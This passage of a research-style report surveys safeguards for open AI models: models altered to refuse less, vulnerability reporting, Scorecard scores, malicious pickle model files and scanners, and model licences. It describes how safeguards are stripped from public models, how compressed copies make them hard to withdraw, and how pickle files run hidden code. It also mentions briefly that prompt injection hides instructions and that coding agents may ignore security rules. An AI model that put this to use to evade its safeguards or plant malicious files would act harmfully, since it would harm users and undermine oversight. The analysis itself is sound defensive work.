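A *content tag* is weaker still, because it warns people without checking who they are. Hugging Face has a "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag for material that is unsuitable for some users. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 language models on the site that refuse fewer requests than usual, and only 1,916 of them (16.5%) had the tag. Some of the untagged models may not have needed it, since a model can refuse less without producing sexual or violent material. But a user who filters out tagged models would still see most of the 11,598.

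### How many public models refuse less

Some developers alter open models so that they refuse fewer requests, and publish the results. The most recent count, in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), is 12,182 Hugging Face repositories published from January 2024 to early March 2026. These are 3,471 original altered models, 547 merges and 8,164 compressed copies.

Altered models made up about 0.46% of the public models that Wu and colleagues collected in February 2026. Two thirds of the altered models were compressed copies, so far fewer were distinct. The copies make the models harder to withdraw, because they remain after the original is deleted.

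The 0.46% is a rough estimate. 10a Labs searched for keywords that suggest a model has been altered and had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results, without checking a sample by hand. The search would miss an altered model with an ordinary name and description, and it didn't cover models from before 2024. The earlier count of 11,598 came from a pool of just over 700,000 language models, a rate of about 1.7%. That rate is higher partly because the pool left out image generators, speech recognisers and other models that don't refuse requests. The two studies also used different methods to find altered models, so the lower rate does not show a decline.

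Neither rate measures harm, because a developer may want fewer refusals for fiction or security research, and an altered model may still refuse some requests. 10a Labs cites research by Sokhansanj in which altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average. It also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended altered models. Its classifier labeled 25% of them explicitly malicious, and the purpose of the rest was unclear.

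### Optional, but open to inspection

This evidence could mean that openness makes safeguards optional. The image checker is separate code that users can leave out, and people have modified thousands of public models to refuse fewer requests. Publishers also can't add a better filter to copies that people have already downloaded.

The other reading is that openness lets outsiders find and fix faults. *Safe Latent Diffusion* could test Stable Diffusion because the model's weights were public. The paper found that the model produced a significant amount of inappropriate content, released a set of tests for measuring the problem, and introduced a safer version that Diffusers now documents. HaloGuard's developers started from one of Alibaba's open models, borrowed part of their alarm rule from Qwen3Guard, and used a public dataset for their multilingual version. Anyone can now run their test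 of paired answers on other open guards, but outsiders can't run it on the weights of Constitutional Classifiers, the closed guard that Anthropic built for its own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that developers of closed models also frequently adopt safety techniques from open ones.

Better open filters do more to prevent accidents than deliberate misuse. A pharmacy that wants a safe chatbot can choose among a dozen free guard models and check how each one handles questions about children, but someone who wants harmful output will not install any of them, however good they become. To hinder misuse, a safeguard has to keep working when a user tries to remove it. For now, the main candidates are changes to the training data that only the makers of base models can afford.

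## Vulnerability reporting, dependency checks and safe model files

A project can harm its users even if its model never gives a bad answer. A bug in Leaflet's website could let one visitor read another's medical questions, and a model file from a stranger could run hidden code on the volunteers' computers. Free tools can automatically find many such problems, but can rarely do the same for bias or harmful answers. Most projects use only some of these tools, and the tools that scan model files miss some attacks and raise many false alarms.

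### Reporting a flaw privately

A *vulnerability* is a fault that an attacker could exploit. GitHub projects usually take bug reports on a public issue page, so a report there can alert attackers before anyone has written a fix. A *security policy*, normally in SECURITY.md, tells people how to report a vulnerability privately. GitHub introduced the file in May 2019 and suggests that maintainers also use it to list the versions that still receive security fixes. The file is voluntary, but some developers are legally required to report vulnerabilities.

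Suppose a user finds the bug in Leaflet's website and emails the address in SECURITY.md. The volunteers confirm the bug, fix it and release a new version. They then publish a *security advisory*, a notice that lists the affected versions and the first safe one. Developers who reuse Leaflet's code may never see the notice, but software that reads advisories can warn them to update.

In *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub*, Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong and colleagues (2025) found a security policy in 303 (45%) of 679 Python package repositories. They chose only packages with at least one published advisory, which have more reason than most to write a policy, so the 45% is not a general adoption rate. Hora and colleagues' 13.5% is a better estimate for well-maintained projects in general. Both samples cover all kinds of software, not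 just machine learning.

The researchers read 302 of the policies to see how people should report a vulnerability:

| Route in the policy | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Email only | 41.1% |
| Link to another site only, such as a programme that pays for reports | 21.5% |
| GitHub's private advisory form only | 12.9% |
| More than one route | 20.5% |
| Public GitHub issue only | 1.0% |
| No route | 3.0% |

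About 94% of the policies offered a private route for reporting vulnerabilities, which is their main purpose. The 3% with no route at all lack the information a reporter needs, much like a risk section left blank.

People don't always follow the policy. After 58 of the projects had set up a private route, people still posted 787 security-related issues on the projects' public issue pages. Outsiders posted 44% of these, although Kancharoendee and colleagues attribute most of them to outsiders. Members, collaborators and past contributors posted the rest. The researchers selected issues by label, and a "security" label doesn't always mark a vulnerability. Their example is a request for more than one access token per user, and its title begins with "[FR]", which usually means "feature request". Some of the 787 were probably harmless suggestions that belonged in public.

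### Most requests for a policy came through one website

*An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (Kanaji, Reid and colleagues, 2025) sampled 711 closed GitHub issues that mentioned SECURITY.md, from software of all kinds, and discarded 190 that were irrelevant or came from bots. Of the remaining 521, 414 (79.5%) asked the maintainers to add the file or pointed out that it was missing. Another 61 asked for changes to the file, such as a new email address. Five asked how to report a vulnerability, in some cases because the project seemed to offer two different routes.

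The researchers take the many requests as a sign of growing awareness. But 250 of them came through huntr.dev, a website that pays people to find vulnerabilities in open-source software. Many of these people had probably already found a fault and needed somewhere to report it, so the requests are weaker evidence about what ordinary developers think. In the paper's conclusion, the researchers give the huntr.dev share as 48.0% of the requests, but 250 is 48.0% of all 521 issues and 60.4% of the requests.

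In a sample that included only closed requests for a SECURITY.md file, half had closed within seven days. A closed request doesn't mean that the maintainers added the file. Kanaji and colleagues also report that requests with a link to further information closed two days sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.92).

### Faults in other people's code

Leaflet's volunteers might write a few hundred lines of code but install dozens of packages, any of which could have a vulnerability. *Dependency scanning* compares a project's packages and version numbers with a database of advisories. If Leaflet uses version 2.3 of a package and 2.5 is the first safe version, a tool such as Dependabot can propose the update. The volunteers then run their tests and accept the update if they pass.

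*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures for machine learning. It covers the GitHub repositories of 52 open language models, which together used 482 different packages. About three quarters of the repositories with a file listing their dependencies listed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Only nine of the 52 (17.3%) had ever accepted a proposed change that dealt with a vulnerability.

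Some of this apparent neglect may be harmless, because a project can include a vulnerable package without ever calling the faulty function, and some repositories exist only to accompany a paper. When maintainers did update a package, half of the updates came within 11 days of the safe version's release. The bigger limit on scanning is that it finds only known faults, so a clean scan doesn't prove that a package is safe. Half of the vulnerabilities in these packages remained undisclosed for more than 56 months, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general.

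Security advisories about language-model software are now fairly common. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found 295 on GitHub from January 2025 to January 2026 by searching for keywords such as "openai" and "langchain". The number depends on how many people look for faults and report them, so a project may have no advisories just because nobody has examined it.

Scanning also can't stop a new attack. In December 2022, attackers replaced a package that PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, depends on. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025) describes how people who installed a test version of PyTorch during a five-day period also got a program that sent information from their computers to the attackers. A scanner would have found nothing because no advisory existed yet. *Pinning* a dependency by its hash gives some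 protection. The developer records a digital fingerprint of the exact file they tested, and the installer rejects any other file.

For a *signed release*, the maintainers use a secret key to create a signature for the file, and users check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file came from whoever holds the secret key and hasn't changed since it was signed, but the code may still contain faults. In the PyTorch case, a signature on PyTorch itself wouldn't have helped, because the attackers had replaced a different package.

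### How Transformers scored 4.4 out of 10

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, offers a free tool called Scorecard that automatically checks a repository's security practices and gives it a score from 0 to 10. OpenSSF runs it every week on the million open-source projects it considers most critical, based on how many other projects depend on them.

Scorecard has 18 standard checks, though the weekly scan omits a few. Each check gets a score from 0 to 10 and a weight based on its risk: 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. The overall score is the weighted average of the checks, excluding any with an unclear result.

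Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running and training models, scored 4.4 on 11 August 2025. These are its results, as recorded by Ecosyste.ms, a public database of open-source projects:

| Check | What Scorecard looks for | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous workflow | No automated jobs that might run an outsider's text as code | 10 | 0 |
| Code review | A person approves changes before they go in | 7.5 | 9 |
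| Maintained | Recent commits and activity on issues | 7.5 | 10 |
| Binary artifacts | No ready-built programs that reviewers can't read | 7.5 | 10 |
| Token permissions | Automated jobs have only the access they need | 7.5 | 0 |
| Vulnerabilities | No known, unfixed faults in the code or its dependencies | 7.5 | 0 (inferred from the total) |
| Security policy | A file such as SECURITY.md | 5 | 10 |
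| Packaging | An automated job builds the published package | 5 | 10 |
| Fuzzing | Tests that feed the program random input | 5 | 0 |
| Static analysis | A tool searches each change for faults | 5 | 0 |
| Pinned dependencies | Exact fingerprints for outside code | 5 | 0 |
| Licence | A recognised open-source licence | 2.5 | 10 |
| Best-practices badge | A badge from OpenSSF's own programme | 2.5 | 0 |

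The weights add up to 77.5, so the calculation is:

(7.5 × 9 + 7.5 × 10 + 7.5 × 10 + 5 × 10 + 5 × 10 + 2.5 × 10) / 77.5 = 342.5 / 77.5 = 4.4

The most serious result is the 0 for dangerous workflows. Scorecard flagged a single line, which tests whether a commit message contains the label "[build-ci-image]". The test can only produce "true" or "false", so an attacker probably couldn't use it to run anything. Without this warning, Transformers would have scored 5.7. The 0 for vulnerabilities, however, means at least ten known faults, which someone should look into even if most turn out not to matter.

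The full marks for the security policy mean only that Scorecard found a SECURITY.md file with a link and some text about disclosure. Scorecard did not test whether anyone replies to emailed reports.

Two of Scorecard's checks on Transformers were inconclusive. Scorecard lacked permission to see whether the project protects its main code from unreviewed changes, and it found no releases whose signatures it could check. CTranslate2, a library for running models efficiently, published release files, but OpenSSF gave it 0 on the signature check because none were signed. A project can therefore score better by publishing no release files than by publishing unsigned ones.

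Projects with the same score can have different weaknesses. TorchRec, a PyTorch library for recommendation systems, also scored 4.4 that day, according to Ecosyste.ms. It got full marks on the critical check that Transformers failed, but no points on any of the medium-risk checks, which include having a security policy. Scorecard does not check model weights, bias or harmful answers, so its score does not measure how a model behaves.

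### Research software scores even lower

Hegewald and Beyer ran Scorecard on 3,248 research repositories in April 2025 and found a mean score of 3.5. Most of the software came from a journal that reviews code before accepting it, so the sample should be better than average. The sample covers all scientific fields, so the results may not hold for machine-learning research.

Some good practices were almost universal. About 99% of the projects that Scorecard could assess had no dangerous workflows, and 63% had no known vulnerabilities. Others were rare:

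- Only 14% of the projects had a release to check, and 97% of those scored 0 for signing.
- Among the projects with a clear result, 14.5% used a tool to update their dependencies.
- For code review, 63% scored 0.

A low score may partly reflect the size of the team, since a researcher who works alone has nobody to review their code. A finished program can score 0 for maintenance because it no longer needs changes. High scores can also mislead, as OpenSSF's dependency check only looks for an enabled update tool. A maintainer who ignores every proposed update still gets full marks on that check.

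*Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026), a larger study, found similar results, with a median score of 2.9 for 5,937 research repositories and 3.9 for those of the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains some of the world's most widely used open-source software. OpenSSF recommends at least 7, but if Apache's typical project falls that far short, 4.4 for Transformers is fairly ordinary.

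No study seems to have run Scorecard on a broad sample of machine-learning repositories, though individual scores are easy to find. Ecosyste.ms lists a score of 6.2 in August 2025 for Hugging Face's library for downloading models, and 4.8 for its library for evaluating them. But these are well-funded company projects, so their scores don't show how volunteer projects do. A researcher could fill much of this gap by matching OpenSSF's public weekly results to a list of machine-learning projects.

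### Why opening a model file can be dangerous

Most people would expect a file of weights to be as harmless as a spreadsheet of numbers. Whether it is depends on the format.

*Pickle* is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python follows them when someone loads the file. The instructions can call almost any Python function, which makes it easy to save complicated models but also lets an attacker add a call that steals passwords or takes control of the computer. The harmful code can run before the user uses the model, with the same access to files as the user's own programs.

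Hugging Face released *safetensors* in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file has a header followed by raw numbers. For each block of numbers, the header gives a name, a number type, a shape and a position. One entry for Leaflet might look like this:

| Name | Number type | Shape | Position in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer1.weight | 16-bit | 4,096 × 4,096 | bytes 0 to 33,554,432 |

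The program that loads the file copies those bytes into memory and arranges them in the stated shape. The format has no way to represent a function call, so an attacker cannot insert one. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that independent security audits have supported this design. GGUF, a common format for compressed language models, also holds only data.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several formats besides pickle that can run code when loaded, including joblib, dill and some NumPy files. It also lists ONNX, a format for moving models between tools, but Kellas and colleagues know of no real attacks that used it.

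Safetensors doesn't make the whole repository safe either. Some models with unusual designs come with their own Python code, which runs during loading if the user turns on a setting to trust it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found about 45,000 repositories with such code across five model-sharing platforms, including that of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese language model. Most of this code is probably harmless, but a user who trusts it takes much the same risk as with a pickle file. Safetensors could also store a harmful model, such as a copy of Leaflet trained to give wrong doses.

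### Pickle is less common in new models

Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files. Repositories with pickle files had about 2.1 billion downloads a month. Most of those downloads went to repositories that also had a safetensors version, so many users may never have opened the pickle file. But 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle files.

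*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate of pickle use, 9.3% among 10,023 popular repositories. The difference doesn't show that pickle use fell by four fifths in a year, because *DITTO* sampled only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier sample has models of every age, including many from before safetensors existed. The researchers also checked whether doubtful files really used pickle, instead of relying on file names alone. Still, the comparison suggests that publishers of new models have mostly moved to safer formats, while older pickle files remain in use.

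Users can protect themselves with a *restricted loader*, which opens pickle files but refuses any function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch now uses one by default, but it also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained at least one model that PyTorch's loader wouldn't load. Some libraries, such as the text-analysis library flair, switch the restriction off in response. Kellas and colleagues built a loader that adapts its list to each library. It blocked all 84 malicious files in their test, but also refused about 20% of the harmless ones.

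### What the scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face scans pickle files with PickleScan and shows the result on the model's page. PickleScan checks the functions that a file calls against lists of safe and dangerous functions, without running the model. This check is difficult because harmless and malicious files can call the same function for different purposes.

In Qin and colleagues' sample of popular models, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 pickle files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers classed all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. They ran PickleScan on these and 685 unlabelled harmless files, and it wrongly flagged a quarter of the 706. Developers who see warnings on a third of files, and find nothing wrong each time, will probably stop reading the warnings.

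*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs each model in a separate process and watches what it does to the computer, such as opening a network connection or reading a password file. Ali and Case compared it with four scanners that only read the file. The table combines their test on 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found on Hugging Face with their test on 252 files known to be harmless.

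| Tool | Malicious models found (of 41) | False alarms (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the middle column is uninformative because the 41 models are the ones it had already found. In a fairer test on the 84 malicious files from Kellas and colleagues' collection, ModelShield caught 47 and PickleScan caught 79. But many of the files ModelShield missed had no harmful effect. Sixteen only printed text, and others needed Windows or a missing package.

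Ali and Case also ran the four file-reading scanners on 10,000 models. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, only eight of which were malicious. ModelShield found five of the eight. The two kinds of tool miss different malicious models, so a platform would do best to run both, but someone would still have to sort through hundreds of false alarms.

Qin and colleagues tried to reduce the false alarms by examining how a file uses each function. Their scanner caught all 92 malicious models in their own test and flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. These are excellent results, but attackers haven't yet had a chance to adapt to the scanner.

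### About one upload in 2,500

The 41 malicious models were among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, or about one in 2,500. Ali and Case found none among 40,000 uploads to ModelScope and Kaggle. They kept scanning until 19 August and found another 105 among 224,164 models, a similar rate. An earlier study they cite, by Zhao and colleagues, found 91 among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. The two studies used different tools, so the difference in rates doesn't show that attacks have become three times as common.

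These counts are probably higher than the number of real attacks. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 models, and two of the later 105, as real-world malware. But the counts could also be too low, since ModelShield missed three of the eight malicious models in the smaller test.

Even a rare attack can reach people quickly. One of the two real attacks gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer, and none of Hugging Face's scanners caught it. The file had 108 downloads in three days, though some may have come from automated programs. A careful user could have noticed a problem, because the page described a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes.

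### A list of ingredients for a model

If someone discovers malicious code or a serious fault in a popular base model, everyone who has built on it needs to know. For ordinary software, a *software bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of a program's components with their versions and licences, helps with this. An AI bill of materials does the same for a model. The one for Leaflet would list its base model, the patient leaflets used for training and every Python package.

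Erfan and colleagues generated their 97,940 lists themselves, so the results show how much information a tool can extract from each repository, not how many publishers provide a bill of materials. Their tool also scores each list out of 100 for completeness, and the mean score was 54.3.

| Part of the list | Maximum points | Average completeness | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
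| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts, such as name and licence | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
| Model card information | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| Links to code, papers and data | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |

The average points add up to about 57, and the tool then deducts some for missing important fields.

A score of 54 overstates how complete the lists are. The required fields include the list's own version and serial number, which the tool fills in itself, and the metadata score was the same for practically every model. Almost every model therefore got 28 of the 57 points whatever its publisher had written, and none scored below 46.6. The 19.5% score for model card information, which includes limitations, safety risks and training data, is more useful because it depends on the publisher. About 73% of the lists had a licence, 39% named a dataset and 25% gave training settings.

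Almost every bill of materials had a description of the model, but only 211 (0.2%) of the descriptions contained more than a placeholder. The tool probably missed some existing descriptions, because the models all had over 100 downloads and many must have had at least a sentence about what they do. A publisher might therefore improve their bill of materials by putting the same facts in fields that software can read.

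### Why security is easier to automate than fairness

A known vulnerability has an identifier, a list of affected versions and often a version that fixes it. A scanner only has to compare version numbers, and the result is the same whether a hospital or a student uses the software. Few people object to a fix unless it breaks something.

The loan fund's developers have no such database for fairness. They have to choose a metric and a limit themselves, and another fund with the same figures could reasonably choose differently. Even then, they have no newer, fairer version of their model to install.

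Security checks also need less work from volunteers than fairness tests do. Hugging Face scans a pickle file whether or not its publisher has thought about security, and a new uploader can avoid the risks of pickle by saving in safetensors. Someone who understands the application has to set up a fairness test. Once the developers have chosen a metric and a limit, however, they can run the test automatically after every change, like a security check.

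Automation helps least with the parts of security that depend on judgement. Prompt injection uses hidden instructions that can't be found by looking up a version number, which may help explain why so few agent projects test for it. Some maintainers now write security rules for AI coding agents, but the agents may not follow them.

The same caution applies to badges and policy files. OpenSSF's best-practices badge would have raised Transformers' score from 4.4 to 4.7 without removing any vulnerabilities, and a SECURITY.md file may contain an address that nobody checks. A record of past advisories with prompt fixes is better evidence, because it shows that someone dealt with real reports. A missing policy file doesn't prove much either. More than half of the projects that Kancharoendee and colleagues studied had no security policy, yet every one of them had at least one published advisory.

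## Licences and use restrictions

Some publishers attach legal terms to their models that forbid certain uses, such as deceiving or harassing people. Security tools can't prevent these uses, because a model can be misused even if its files have no faults. In April 2025, about a fifth of licensed models on Hugging Face had terms restricting use. These terms rarely show up in applications built on the models, and no publisher seems to have sued anyone for breaking them.

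### A notice, a policy and a licence

Suppose Leaflet's volunteers don't want patients to rely on their medicines chatbot yet. They could write this down in three ways that look alike but differ in legal force.

| | "Research only" line in the README | Acceptable-use policy | Behavioural-use licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks | Keep the model out of real products | Avoid the uses on a list | Avoid the uses on a list, and pass the same restrictions on |
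| Whom it binds | Probably nobody, if the licence permits more | People who agreed to it, or everyone under the licence if the policy is part of it | Anyone who relies on the licence to use or share the model |
| Who could enforce it | Probably nobody | The publisher | The publisher, or whoever else owns the rights |

A "research only" line is a weak restriction if the repository also has an Apache 2.0 licence file, because Apache 2.0 permits commercial use and a business could reasonably rely on it. The out-of-scope uses listed in a model card have much the same problem. A "research only" line matters more when the repository has no licence, because the developers then keep full copyright by default and the line might be the only permission anyone has.

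Research-only terms can also be part of a binding licence, and they may apply to only one model in a family. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Alibaba released three larger Qwen2.5 models under Apache 2.0 but released the 3-billion-parameter model under a research licence for non-commercial use.

How strongly an acceptable-use policy binds users depends on how the publisher attaches it to the model. Meta made its policy part of the Llama 3.1 licence, so anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the weights of Apertus, a Swiss open-weight model, were released under Apache 2.0, with a download gate that records each person's agreement to its policy. But Apache 2.0 allows people to share ungated copies, which others can use without agreeing to the policy.

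### An OpenRAIL licence, clause by clause

The most common behavioural-use licences are Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs). RAILs labelled "Open" allow commercial use and sharing as long as the restrictions stay in place. In August 2022, BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, published a version that can be used for any model. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of licences, has the full text under the title *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*.

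Under paragraphs 2 and 3, anyone may copy, change, share and sell the model worldwide without paying the licensor. The licensor can't withdraw the copyright licence from people who keep to the terms.

Paragraph 4 requires people who pass on the model or a derivative to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own legal terms and to tell recipients about them. They must also supply a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the copyright notices. Apart from that, they can choose their own terms for the derivative.

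This duty is broad because "distribution" includes running the model as an online service, and "derivatives" include both fine-tunes and new models trained on the original's output to behave like it. If Leaflet's base model had this licence, the volunteers would have to include the restrictions in Leaflet's own licence. A pharmacy that offered Leaflet on its website would then have to require its customers to follow them too.

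Paragraph 5 forbids 13 uses, which an attachment lists. In shortened form, they are:

- breaking any applicable law
- exploiting or harming minors
- spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others
- spreading personal information that could harm someone
- publishing machine-generated content without saying that it is machine-generated
- defaming or harassing people
- impersonating people without their consent
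- making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights or create a binding obligation
- discriminating against or harming people because of their social behaviour or personality
- exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, such as age, to influence people in a harmful way
- discriminating on the basis of legally protected characteristics
- giving medical advice or interpreting medical results
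- producing information for use in justice, policing, immigration or asylum

Some of these restrictions depend on intent, while others apply however careful the user is. The ban on medical advice has no exception for systems that are well tested or supervised by a pharmacist, so it would probably rule out Leaflet altogether. In *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the RAIL Initiative advises people who think their forbidden use is harmless to ask the licensor for permission.

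The small loan fund would have trouble complying with the licence too. A loan is a binding obligation, so a person would have to take part in each lending decision. The fund would also have to avoid any use that "has the effect of" discriminating against protected groups, but the licence doesn't specify a fairness metric, and the fund's model passed one test of equal treatment and failed two others.

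Under paragraph 6, the licensor claims no rights in the model's output, and users are accountable for what they do with it. Under paragraph 7, the licensor reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses remotely, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Remote restriction could work for a hosted service, but not for downloaded copies. Most of the remaining text disclaims warranties and liability, as open-source licences do. The licence sets no penalty for a forbidden use and no procedure for reporting one.

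### Apache 2.0 and company licences

| | Apache 2.0 | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Meta's Llama licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | The 13 above | Those in Meta's acceptable-use policy |
| Duties when sharing | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changes | The same, plus pass on the use restrictions | Follow Meta's rules on naming, attribution and acceptable use |
| Limit on commercial use | None | None, outside the forbidden uses | Llama 2 needs an extra licence above 700 million monthly users |

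Someone who runs a scam with a machine-learning model may be guilty of fraud, whatever the model's licence. The scam also breaches the licence if the model is released under OpenRAIL or Llama terms, but not if it is released under Apache.

Company licences often combine rules against harm with rules that protect the company's business, so a licence can fall short of open source for reasons unrelated to safety. Llama 2's limit of 700 million users, for example, affects only Meta's largest competitors. Mistral released its Large 4 model in October 2026 under an adapted version of the permissive MIT licence. According to *Mistral Large 4* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, people can use the model freely unless they sell model hosting. Amazon also wrote its own licence for Ergo, which it released in December 2026. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes that licence as generous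 but not open source.

Licences also vary in which harmful uses they forbid. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, compared 77 clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences forbade discrimination, disinformation and illegal uses, but fewer dealt with health or the military. Only Llama 2's terms required developers to tell end users about a system's known dangers, the closest any of the seven came to requiring a risk section.

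Companies can also drop use restrictions from later versions of a model. Google released Gemma 2 with a prohibited-use policy, but a licence table in *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) lists a Gemma 4 model under plain Apache 2.0. A developer who switches from Gemma 2 to that model no longer has to follow a list of forbidden uses or pass it on.

### How many models restrict use

Behavioural-use licences spread quickly after the release of Stable Diffusion, which had one. McDuff and colleagues counted the models on Hugging Face with a RAIL licence:

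| Date | Models with a RAIL licence | Share of models with any licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |

Another 3,566 models had the Llama 2 licence in January 2024, which brings the total to about 26% of the 174,163 licensed models.

Text-to-image models were the most common type with RAIL licences, and many were probably fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion whose makers had to keep its restrictions. The figure therefore doesn't show that a quarter of publishers had thought about how people might misuse their models. By downloads, RAIL licences came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

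The latest licence count covering all of Hugging Face seems to be from April 2025. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 114,797 models with machine-learning licences, a category for licences with terms on how people use a model. These were 19.0% of the 605,367 models whose licences the researchers classified, and about 7% of all 1.63 million models on the site.

The number of models with restrictions had therefore grown about two and a half times in 15 months, but their share had fallen from about 26% to 19%. The true fall may be smaller, because the 2025 total includes 81,896 models with an unknown licence. Without them, the share would be 22%. The two research groups may also have defined the category slightly differently.

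Many individuals choose no licence at all. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,988 Hugging Face models used by GitHub projects and reports 902 missing licences among individual developers and 339 among companies. A developer from a well-known project told McDuff and colleagues that licensing was "not our expertise" and would have needed resources the team didn't have. If such a project struggles with licensing, a hobbyist is unlikely to write a careful list of forbidden uses.

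### Restrictions rarely reach the application

A restriction can affect only people who know about it, so its terms have to reach each person who receives the work. Even simple licence terms often get lost. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examines three permissive licences, including MIT and Apache 2.0. These don't restrict use, but anyone who shares the work must include the licence text and keep the copyright notices.

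The researchers built 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and a GitHub application that loads the model. In 28,724 of these chains, the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels. Among the 4,077 models in this permissive group, 132 (3.2%) had both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the 16,408 applications. One likely reason is that Hugging Face treats the licence as a label on the model card, while GitHub projects usually have a licence file.

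Company lawyers don't seem to help much. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations on Hugging Face, only seven met both requirements. When a model had both documents, applications kept its notice in only 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (5.75%).

The researchers searched only files with likely names, such as LICENSE and README. When checked against full scans of 1,089 repositories, this method found at least one of the licences in 93.6% and all of them in 68.6%. It did worst on applications, where it missed every licence in 15% of the sample. The paper states that the team ran no full scans of applications, which contradicts its table. The true rate of preserved notices may be somewhat above 5.75%, but search errors are unlikely to account for most of the missing notices.

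None of this shows whether use restrictions carry over, because the licences in that audit have none. In *Don't Trust the Label*, the same group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, and compared the licence category at each step in the 87,639 chains where all three licences were known. Machine-learning licences carried over from dataset to model in 55.8% of cases, but from model to application in only 4.2%. Most of the applications had a permissive licence instead.

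StarCoder, a model that writes code, has an OpenRAIL licence. Of the applications built on it, 321 had a known licence of their own, and only seven of these kept a machine-learning licence.

*Copyleft* licences, which require derivative works to use the same terms, survived this step much more often, at 39.0%. Software developers have known copyleft for decades and have tools that warn them about it. No comparable tool warns them when the licence of a model they load forbids its use for surveillance or medical advice.

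The researchers also traced a chain in which a ban on commercial use disappeared:

1. Upstage published the language model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use.
2. A GitHub application called ai-gradio integrated the model. The researchers could find no recognisable licence for the application.
3. A developer who builds a paid product on ai-gradio sees nothing there about the ban, and could break it without knowing.

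The developer could still learn about the ban from SOLAR's own page. But a project like ai-gradio lets people use models without dealing with each one directly, so many users may never open that page.

### A missing label isn't always a breach

The 4.2% figure measures licence labels, and an application can drop the label without breaking the licence. Many applications contain no weights and download the model from Hugging Face when they run. Their developers can generally put their own code under MIT, while the weights keep their original licence. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M also exempts the source code that accompanies a model from the duty to pass on the restrictions. A company that hosts the model for customers has a much clearer duty, because the licence counts hosting as distribution. *Don't Trust the Label* doesn't separate these cases, and it might not have counted a README warning about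 StarCoder's restrictions as a licence label.

In a 2025 paper, Jewitt and colleagues judged that 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and applications broke the model's licence. Under two older sets of compatibility rules, the rate was 1.1% or 3.2%. The result depends heavily on the legal reading behind their own rules, which reflect a common requirement in machine-learning licences that applications include the model's terms even if the application's code has a different licence. Replacing a machine-learning licence with a permissive one accounted for 84.9% of the breaches they counted.

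That paper also put the survival rate of machine-learning licences at 0.4%, compared with 4.2% in 2026. The higher figure probably doesn't reflect an improvement, because the newer study covers only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models that declare their training data, and popular models are overrepresented. The figures may also leave out company licences, because the researchers counted the label "other" as unknown and dropped chains with labels they couldn't classify.

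Wang and colleagues report an even higher rate of problems, with at least one licence conflict in 52% of supply chains. But they count a missing licence as a conflict, and also an MIT-licensed program that uses an Apache-licensed model. Few publishers would object to the second, so the 52% figure is a poor measure of how often people ignore a ban on harmful uses.

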